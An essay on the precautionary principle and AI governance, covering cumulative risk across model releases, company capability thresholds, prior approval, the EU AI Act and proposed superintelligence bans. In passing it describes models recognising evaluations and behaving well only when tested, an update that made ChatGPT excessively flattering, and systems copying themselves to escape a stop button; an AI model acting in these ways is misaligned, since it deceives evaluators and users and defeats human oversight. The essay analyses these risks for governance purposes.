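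The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no dangerous actions. By the same arithmetic as for the DNA experiments, the rate in real use is probably below

3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000.

But suppose the model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the tests are then informative, and the limit rises to

3 / 300 = 1 in 100.

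If the model recognises every test, the developer learns nothing about how often it would act dangerously when it doesn't expect to be checked.

A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't prove that it would behave badly outside one. Many tests are obviously artificial, and a model's output may mention this without its behaviour changing. Testers can use more realistic tasks and keep monitoring a system after release. Car regulators learned the need for such checks from Volkswagen, whose engineers had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers discovered the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. Monitoring in use works for pollution, which does its damage gradually, but it would come too late for a system whose first serious failure was catastrophic.

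### Copies and speed

The Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA relied partly on bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. AI has no real equivalent, because a model works just as well on anyone else's computers as on its developer's, provided they have enough chips. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once somebody releases the weights.

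Secrecy may not hold for long either. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which lost secrets to Soviet spies despite wartime security. Ord expects key AI ideas to leak at a similar rate even under the same level of security. A developer that plans to do its safety work just before building a dangerous system would therefore have little time before rivals caught up.

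AI also changes much faster than the rules for it. The OECD cites a European Environment Agency warning that by the time there is clear evidence of harm, a company may have modified its technology and can declare the new version safe. British asbestos factories benefited from this for decades. An AI company may replace a model before researchers have published their results on it.

### Where AI is easier to govern

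Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Only one firm, the Dutch company ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. According to Hatz, several proposals therefore treat chips as the counterpart of the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. One of them, *Chips for Peace*, would share AI's benefits widely among countries that regulate their developers and restrict the supply of chips to countries that don't.

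Chips are harder to police than plutonium in one respect. Plutonium has few uses, so an inspector who finds an undeclared stock knows that something is wrong. The same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather, so an inspector has to find out what they are computing. Violations of the CFC ban were much easier to detect. In 2018 scientists discovered from air measurements alone that someone was still making a banned CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China.

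The small number of frontier AI developers also helps governments, which can deal with these companies directly, as they did with the main CFC manufacturers. They could not have supervised every owner of a spray can. AI companies can also observe and correct their products in ways that a seed company can't. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and began to withdraw it within days. Testers can also run the same model through thousands of dangerous situations, which nobody can do with a reactor.

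Independent researchers can test a closed AI model only on its developer's terms. American crop scientists had a similar problem with GM seeds, and 26 of them complained in 2009 that the companies' control over the seeds was inhibiting their research.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests nuclear-style governance for AI that is dangerous, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that people can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but accessible, it suggests that the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model. The same system can move from the first group to the second. Inspectors can find the data centre while a company is training the system. Once someone publishes the weights, running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did, so regulators have to rely much more on users' cooperation.

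### Steel's argument from history

Four cases can't show which mistake regulators usually make, but Steel argues from a longer record. In environmental policy he finds "many cases of prolonged and ultimately costly delays" and relatively few rushes into unnecessary and seriously harmful regulation. He concludes that policymakers need a corrective towards greater balance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "inductive evidence" for changing how governments regulate risk.

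Much of the evidence comes from *Late lessons from early warnings*. Its first volume covered only hazards that governments had neglected, so in the second, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had actually regulated and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions: a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, extra planting of American corn against a blight, and the swine flu vaccination of 1976.

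The 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign shows that responding to a false alarm can cause deaths. After a new flu strain infected a group of soldiers in New Jersey, President Gerald Ford decided to "gamble on the side of caution" and vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until an epidemic looked more likely. Others thought distribution would then take too long. About 40 million people were vaccinated and the epidemic never came, but by mid-December officials had received 107 reports of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people.

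Hansen and Tickner classified only four of the 88 cases as false alarms, but the other 84 were not all cases of justified precaution. They judged 28 to be real risks, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, and 32 to be undecided, including GM crops. In 11 cases nobody had regulated anything, and in the remaining 13 the critics had overlooked other risks or a trade-off between risks. If all the undecided cases turned out to be needless regulation, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

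The definition of a false alarm matters even more than the sorting of cases. It depends on whether a risk existed, not on whether the regulation did more good than harm. A government that banned a slightly dangerous product would not have raised a false alarm, even if the ban caused many more deaths than the product would have. Nuclear power doesn't count as a false alarm either. Hansen and Tickner object that its defenders looked too narrowly at accidents and ignored waste and cost, but they don't weigh these against deaths from coal. Regulation can also stop a useful product before anyone has sold it, and historians may then be unable to identify who was harmed.

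The study refutes many of the critics' favourite examples and supports Steel's claim that governments have often acted too late. It doesn't show how often precaution has done more harm than good.

Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, bioethics and normative justification*, argues that past disasters don't show that a precautionary principle would have prevented them. Britain, for example, had asbestos rules from 1931 but hardly enforced them. Munthe adds that Steel needs an ethical argument to show that the delays were errors, since history alone can't determine how much risk people should have accepted.

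### From single hazards to a general-purpose technology

Even a sound historical argument might not apply to AI. Boyer (2019), who defended precaution against Peterson under the name Boyer-Kassem, points out in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Steel's evidence covers health and environmental catastrophes that had a plausible mechanism, but that Steel applies his principle much more widely. An AI-assisted pandemic fits fairly well among the catastrophes this evidence covers, but a gradual loss of human influence does not.

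Most of the hazards in the record were also single substances or products, and they often had substitutes. Hansen and Tickner found that alternatives made false alarms less harmful. For example, when regulators were slow to approve irradiated food, factories could still prevent infections with better hygiene. No single substitute can replace a general-purpose technology, because restricting it affects medicine, software and education at once.

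The OECD imagines a regulator with modern scientific knowledge who has to approve the first steam engine. The regulator foresees global warming and might well refuse, which would also prevent the industrial growth that lifted much of humanity out of scarcity. The OECD suggests that the regulator start with small trials and regular reviews instead of choosing between a ban and full approval.

The reasons for delay with earlier technologies apply to AI better than the frequency of error does. In nearly every case in *Late lessons*, companies expected to profit from continuing, while other people bore most of the damage. Public research money also went mainly to development. The European Union spent only about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on investigating their hazards. AI developers have the same incentive to continue, although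 several, unlike the asbestos companies, have warned the public about their own product.

The history of steam power suggests how Steel's argument could apply to a technology as broad as AI. By 1848 exploding boilers on American steamboats had killed more than 2,500 people, but Congress did not set up an effective inspection system until 1852. This was the kind of harmful delay Steel describes, and the remedy was to inspect boilers rather than hold back steam power. AI that helps people make biological weapons is a similarly specific danger, which regulators can address while leaving most other uses alone. Loss of control, however, could arise from the general abilities that make AI useful, and none of Steel's historical cases resembles that.

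## Applying precaution to a series of AI decisions

AI developers release models in a series, and some of the danger is *cumulative risk*, which builds up over many decisions that each add little. Officials usually apply the precautionary principle to one decision at a time, so they may never face a decision dangerous enough to trigger it. By contrast, American inspectors after 1852 could judge steamboat boilers one at a time, because a boiler on one boat did not weaken the boilers on the others.

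### Twenty releases and a 1% threshold

Stefánsson's objection to judging policies separately applies here. If a government blocks only decisions that carry more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, it can approve twenty releases that each add an independent 0.1% chance, although together they carry about 2%. A regulator can review the applications together if twenty companies apply for licences at once, but if developers release twenty models one after another over several years, nobody may ever have to decide on them as a group.

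Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that this is the typical case. Dangers that are likely and harmful enough to trigger a precautionary principle have usually accumulated over time. This is a problem for the principle's supporters, because much of its appeal is that it seems to stop governments from delaying action on dangers that are hard to quantify. Thoma concludes that the principle must be *diachronic*, meaning that it constrains a whole course of action over time, and that the usual formulations lack the structure for this.

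Drivers can make the same mistake. Someone who ignores any risk below one in a billion might decide to wear a seatbelt for a 500-mile journey, then notice that the risk on each short stretch is below that limit and drive the whole way without it. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses this example to argue for setting a policy based on the total risk, which for death in a car crash is about 1 in 100 over a lifetime.

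The simplest rule of this kind for AI is a running total. The government would stop the eleventh release, because ten carry a combined risk of 0.996% and eleven carry 1.09%. Alternatively, it could divide the 1% limit among all twenty releases in advance, allowing each about 0.05%. Either way, it has to decide questions that the Rio and Wingspread texts leave open, such as when the count starts and whose releases it includes. If each company kept its own count, five companies with four releases each would all be well inside the limit.

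Thoma thinks even a diachronic principle invites procrastination. Thresholds of harm and likelihood are vague, and nobody can defend a limit of exactly 1% or measure a model's contribution to a tenth of a point. If the limit is "about 1%", the eleventh release doesn't clearly cross it and neither does the twelfth. A government could sincerely intend to stop but keep putting it off because no particular release is clearly the one to stop at.

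People also tend to ignore past risks, so after ten safe releases, officials may no longer count the risk those releases carried. The next ten have a combined risk of 0.996%, just under the limit, so the government approves them too, even though it would have rejected all twenty as a single plan.

It is partly sensible to ignore past releases when deciding on a new one, just as it is often sensible to ignore money already spent. If a company has withdrawn a hosted model and nothing went wrong, the danger from that model is mostly over. But if people have downloaded the weights, somebody may still misuse them years later, so that danger should count towards today's total. A safe record is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every release in a series carries a 0.2% risk and a 50% chance that none carries any. Ten safe releases would lower the chance that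 the series is dangerous only from 50% to 49.5%.

There is an economic argument for setting a binding limit at the start. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* models decision-makers whose past actions add up towards a tipping point, and who can't tell whether they have already passed it. The plan that looked best at the outset later stops looking best, so they depart from it. A precautionary limit can help them keep to it. The paper proves that such a limit is optimal when people are unlikely to pass the tipping point early, because they would otherwise speed up too quickly. This sounds a lot like a technology whose first few releases have gone well, though the model is general and its tipping point is much tidier than anything in AI.

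### Vredenburgh on the scope of the decision

Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI. One slightly better model adds very little risk and may improve medical care or public services, so a precautionary principle is likely to favour releasing it. The same principle would probably recommend caution if it were applied to the whole set of decisions to develop and deploy advanced AI. This is clearest for Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophes, where the potential damage grows as more institutions depend on AI. But it also holds for a sudden takeover if each more capable system raises the total chance of a takeover.

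The principle supports opposite decisions under the two scopes, so no option is right under both, and it doesn't settle which scope to use. Vredenburgh expects the choice to depend on politicians' time horizons and, given their record on climate change, doubts that they will choose a scope that leads to a ban. Regulators have also traditionally dealt badly with cumulative effects, according to the European Environment Agency.

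Much of the difficulty comes from having a threshold at all. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion and the government counts every bit of risk as a cost. One release then has an expected loss of £10 billion and twenty have £198 billion, so it matters little whether officials add up the losses together or separately. The calculation also allows answers between one release and all of them. If the first model brings benefits of £50 billion and each later one brings half as much as the one before, the figures are:

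| Releases | Total benefit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50bn | £10bn |
| 3 | £87.5bn | £30bn |
| 4 | £93.8bn | £40bn |
| 20 | £100bn | £198bn |

The government should stop after three releases, because the fourth adds about £6 billion in benefits and £10 billion in expected losses. An official would have approved AI after considering only the first release, but rejected it after considering only the full programme. However, this solution requires a probability and a size for the loss. Under premises 2 and 3 nobody has these, so anyone who accepts those premises still has to choose a scope.

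### Four kinds of policy

Governments and companies already make this choice, though they seldom describe it that way. Their policies differ in what is judged and who has to provide the evidence.

| Policy | What it judges | Who must show what | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company threshold | One model | The developer must satisfy itself that the model lacks a dangerous ability | Tests that rule the ability out, or strong enough safeguards |
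| Prior approval | One product | The developer must convince a regulator that the product is safe | The regulator's approval |
| Statute, such as the EU AI Act | A class of uses or models | Lawmakers choose the class, and developers show that they follow its rules | An amendment, or proof that a model doesn't belong in the class |
| Prohibition | The whole programme to build superintelligence | Those who want to build it must show that people could control it | In one proposal, scientific consensus and public support |

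### Company thresholds and dangers nobody can rule out

Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold concerns help with biological and similar weapons, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was comfortably below it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the nearer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic therefore activated the safeguards for this threshold on Claude Opus 4 while it continued to investigate whether the model needed them.

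These protections included classifiers (AI systems that read requests and answers and block help with biological weapons) and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It also started early because it expected its first attempt to have flaws and wanted time to find them.

A "cannot rule out" trigger reverses the burden of proof on a narrow question. The developer has to show that a model lacks one ability, which is much easier than showing that it is safe, and failing to do so leads to extra safeguards instead of a ban. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a statistical version. If the confidence interval around a test result overlaps the threshold, the developer should test more. Suppose the threshold is solving half the tasks in a test:

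42 of 100 tasks solved: between 32% and 52%, so the developer can't rule it out

420 of 1,000 tasks solved: between 39% and 45%, so it can

The rule gives developers a reason to run larger tests. But a narrow interval does not help if the test measures the wrong thing, so the paper also recommends a margin of safety, such as setting the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High", which requires safeguards before a model's release, and "Critical", which also requires them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. After scores on hacking challenges rose from 27% to 76% in three months of 2025, OpenAI announced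 in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it would plan as though every new model could reach High.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development, and that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the company's latest models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI applies the same logic to individual alerts from its new monitoring system. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes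 to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring required extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, and it acknowledged that these measures delayed its research. As far as customers could tell, the measures were short-lived, since GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November.

The main objection is that the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides how to respond to the results. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the leadership can reject, although a committee of the board oversees those decisions. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI dismantled the team responsible for these assessments soon after the Astra announcement. Anthropic describes its own policy as voluntary and brought new versions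 into force in April, May and July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticises an earlier change. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It reached the third in 2025 without publishing a definition of the fourth, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated.

There can be good reasons to revise a policy. The organisers of Asilomar wanted their rules to change as evidence came in. But a company can loosen its thresholds as easily as it can tighten them, and it usually has a product to sell when it loosens them.

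Company thresholds also do little about cumulative risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that assessing a model's capabilities does not fully assess risk. Twenty models could each fall just short of a threshold and still be dangerous together, especially if they come from different companies.

### Anthropic's November finding

One recent decision had a wider scope. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. On November 10, 2026, the company told investors that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably had not met it. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that both statements can be true, because the statement to investors is about where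 the company's research is going and the earlier one is about a single model.

A threshold for speed has to work this way, since no model has a rate of progress by itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows how the choice of comparison can go wrong. Its proposed threshold is an improvement rate, caused by AI, of at least five times the baseline, measured between two successive models from one company that came out at least three months apart. Suppose the baseline is 1 point a month, and a company now releases a model every month, each 6 points better than the last. No two successive models are three months apart, so the company never crosses the threshold. The paper's remedy is to compare each model with an earlier one:

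(3 × 6 points) / 3 months = 6 points a month, or six times the baseline.

Judged in pairs, the monthly releases never trigger the rule, but as a series they do.

Anthropic also acted on a forecast, which is more precautionary than waiting until a model has already sped up research. But outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations about its own future models, and another company could just as honestly forecast that it will stay below the threshold. The finding appeared in a document for prospective shareholders, who might see faster progress as a reason to buy.

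What the threshold requires matters more than who announces it. A week before the finding, 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reported that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and was considering a policy change to keep humans in control. Keeping humans in control would limit how the company does its research, but not necessarily how fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus to mean that it would slow the most advanced development only along with the rest of the industry.

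### Prior approval

Prior approval takes the decision away from the developer. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) report that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos that spring led even fairly laissez-faire people in the American government and think tanks to consider prior approval. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, goes further in *Statement*. He wants every country to make AI companies guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, before development and again before release. This licensing requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Wingspread does.

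*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) observes that regulators often avoid deciding how much risk is too much by waiting until they have enough evidence. If a product can stay on the market in the meantime, the public bears the risk of the delay. Requiring approval before release shifts the burden of delay to the developer, who then has a strong reason to produce the evidence.

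The usual objection, which the same paper discusses, is that this kind of precaution fails a cost-benefit test because people lose too much of the technology's benefits. Requiring a guarantee of safety makes the objection stronger. No developer could honestly guarantee that a highly capable model will never cause serious harm, so a regulator who took the requirement literally would approve nothing. One who read it less strictly would still have to set a threshold for how much doubt to accept before granting a licence.

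Medicines are the familiar model for prior approval. Regulators can sensibly judge them one at a time because a bad drug harms the people who take it, doctors can stop prescribing it, and approving it doesn't make the next drug more dangerous. An AI regulator that judged models the same way could approve all twenty releases. To avoid this, it would have to keep a running total of risk across companies and perhaps refuse a model that was no worse than those it had already approved. The developer would find this unfair, and a court might agree.

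Carpenter and colleagues suggest studying AI catastrophes with an equivalent of the US Treasury's terrorism exercise, whatever form of regulation the government chooses. Every year the Treasury sends insurers a detailed scenario of a terrorist attack and asks what it would cost. In the 2026 version, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. A scenario like this covers a failure that involves many companies' systems at once, which a test of one product would miss. The exercise estimates the size of a loss but not its probability, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the method.

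### The EU AI Act

A statute can cover many decisions at once. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets rules for others according to their risk. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must show that they meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight, and in most cases they may do the checking themselves.

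The Act treats general-purpose models separately. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof on that question, but it does not have to prove that the model is safe.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but those for high-risk systems have not yet begun. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, so the delay is sixteen months, which is long enough for several generations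 of AI models. The main weakness of judging AI systems by class is that lawmakers have to describe the dangerous ones in advance and can't easily keep up when the systems change.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, object that the Act does not confront the risk of human extinction. It requires a way to stop high-risk systems, but they doubt that a stop button would work on a system able to copy itself elsewhere. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down fully before they began training it, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The criticism of the European law is slightly too strong, since the code of practice that accompanies its rules on general-purpose models lists loss of control as a risk for developers to assess. But the code leaves most of the assessment to the developers,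 and it covers each company's models separately, without limiting the total risk from all of them.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

Only a prohibition applies precaution to the whole programme. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills for a ban in the US and British legislatures. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the British bill, from the MP Alex Sobel, but that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

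Under a prohibition, those who want to build superintelligence have to make the case for lifting the ban, and nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* requires both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably and strong public support before the ban is lifted. It sets no threshold for either, so people could disagree about whether a few well-known dissenters are enough to prevent a consensus.

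Opponents mostly point to the losses a ban would cause and the danger that a rival would ignore it. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), for example, argues for regulation and better security instead.

A more basic difficulty is that a ban on superintelligence has to define something nobody has built. Each new model is only somewhat better than the last, so its developer can say, with some justification, that it isn't superintelligent either. This is Thoma's problem of vagueness again. A law that bans only superintelligence would therefore permit every step towards it. Supporters can avoid this by prohibiting something that inspectors can check along the way, such as training runs above a certain size. Aguirre proposes halting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That is closer to a rule about the programme, but its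 boundary is also vague, since AI already does part of the research at leading companies and Anthropic's own threshold depends on how much AI speeds up the work.

Miotti's remark about warning shots touches on a disagreement over how a ban could come about. The philosophers Vredenburgh was responding to thought governments were more likely to ban AI after an accident than after careful reflection. Vredenburgh partly agrees, but objects that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope that an accident would win support for a ban would be using the victims as a means to an end. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change people's minds without being a catastrophe itself. The break-in at Hugging Face did not persuade the British government, even though it was serious enough for a UN scientific panel to warn that current safeguards were "unravelling".

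International support is broad, but mostly for milder measures. In September 2026, the same week as that warning, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The countries, Guterres and the company heads could all agree to human control without agreeing on which release, if any, would threaten it.

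### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI, without a new agreement and before anyone has established how likely extinction is. In their view, precaution has become a general principle of international law and now covers any scientifically uncertain threat to humanity's existence. They base the duty to regulate on this principle together with states' obligation under human rights law to protect life.

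If they are right, a government could not use scientific uncertainty to justify inaction. Their claim about human rights has some support, since the UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that the duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies.

The claim about precaution is less secure. European courts treat precaution as a general principle of EU law. But in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it was also a general principle of international law, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it customary law. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content, and note that the first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, does not specifically address existential risk. They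 present this as a gap, but it could also be evidence that states don't think they have such a duty.

They require very little evidence. They rely on general agreement that the risk of extinction is not zero, and Manson's imaginary asteroid would meet that standard. Human rights courts have usually required stronger evidence. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, looks for a "real and immediate" risk when it decides whether the authorities should have protected someone from an attack. The right to life also applies to people whom advanced AI might cure, so a state could invoke that right against a long ban.

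Even a court that accepted the whole argument would struggle to say what the duty requires. A government might claim to have met it by passing something like the EU AI Act, or by making companies publish their thresholds. The law would require the government to do something about AI without specifying whether to judge the model, the product, the class or the programme.

### Precaution as a choice of direction

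Stirling (2016) thinks the purpose of precaution is to steer innovation, not to block it. Technologies branch as they develop, so worries about one branch help to favour others. Precaution means taking the time to gather more information, considering a wider range of options, and examining the claimed benefits as closely as the alleged risks. It does not necessarily mean banning anything.

Officials would then also ask where the series of twenty releases is heading and whether another series could bring most of the same benefits, as well as whether the next model is safe enough. For instance, a government that wants new medicines could pay for AI systems that only design proteins or analyse scans, and be slower to allow general agents that write and run their own code. Aguirre makes a similar distinction between controllable tools that cure diseases and what he calls a "race-to-replace".

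Checking a release's benefits matters most late in a series. Developers tend to defend the next model by listing everything AI might do for medicine, but the existing models would already do some of that. In the earlier example, the full programme was worth £100 billion and the fourth release added only about £6 billion. An official who credited the fourth release with the full £100 billion would approve it and, by the same reasoning, every other release.

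Treating precaution as a choice of direction also makes it a public matter. How much a society wants to rely on AI agents, and for what, depends partly on the kind of life people want, which safety engineers have no special authority to decide. The Wingspread Statement called for an open and democratic process for much the same reason. Such a process would be particularly useful for addressing the gradual loss of human influence, because testing a single model cannot show whether people are giving up too many decisions.

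Steering AI toward safe uses works only if they can be developed separately from the dangerous ones, and that may not be possible. The general reasoning that helps a model design a drug also helps it find flaws in software, and a company that trains one large model can adapt it to thousands of uses. A government that tried to encourage the safe uses might fund the general system it was trying to avoid. People in different countries may also choose different directions, and a model that one country allows can reach the others within a day if its developer publishes the weights.
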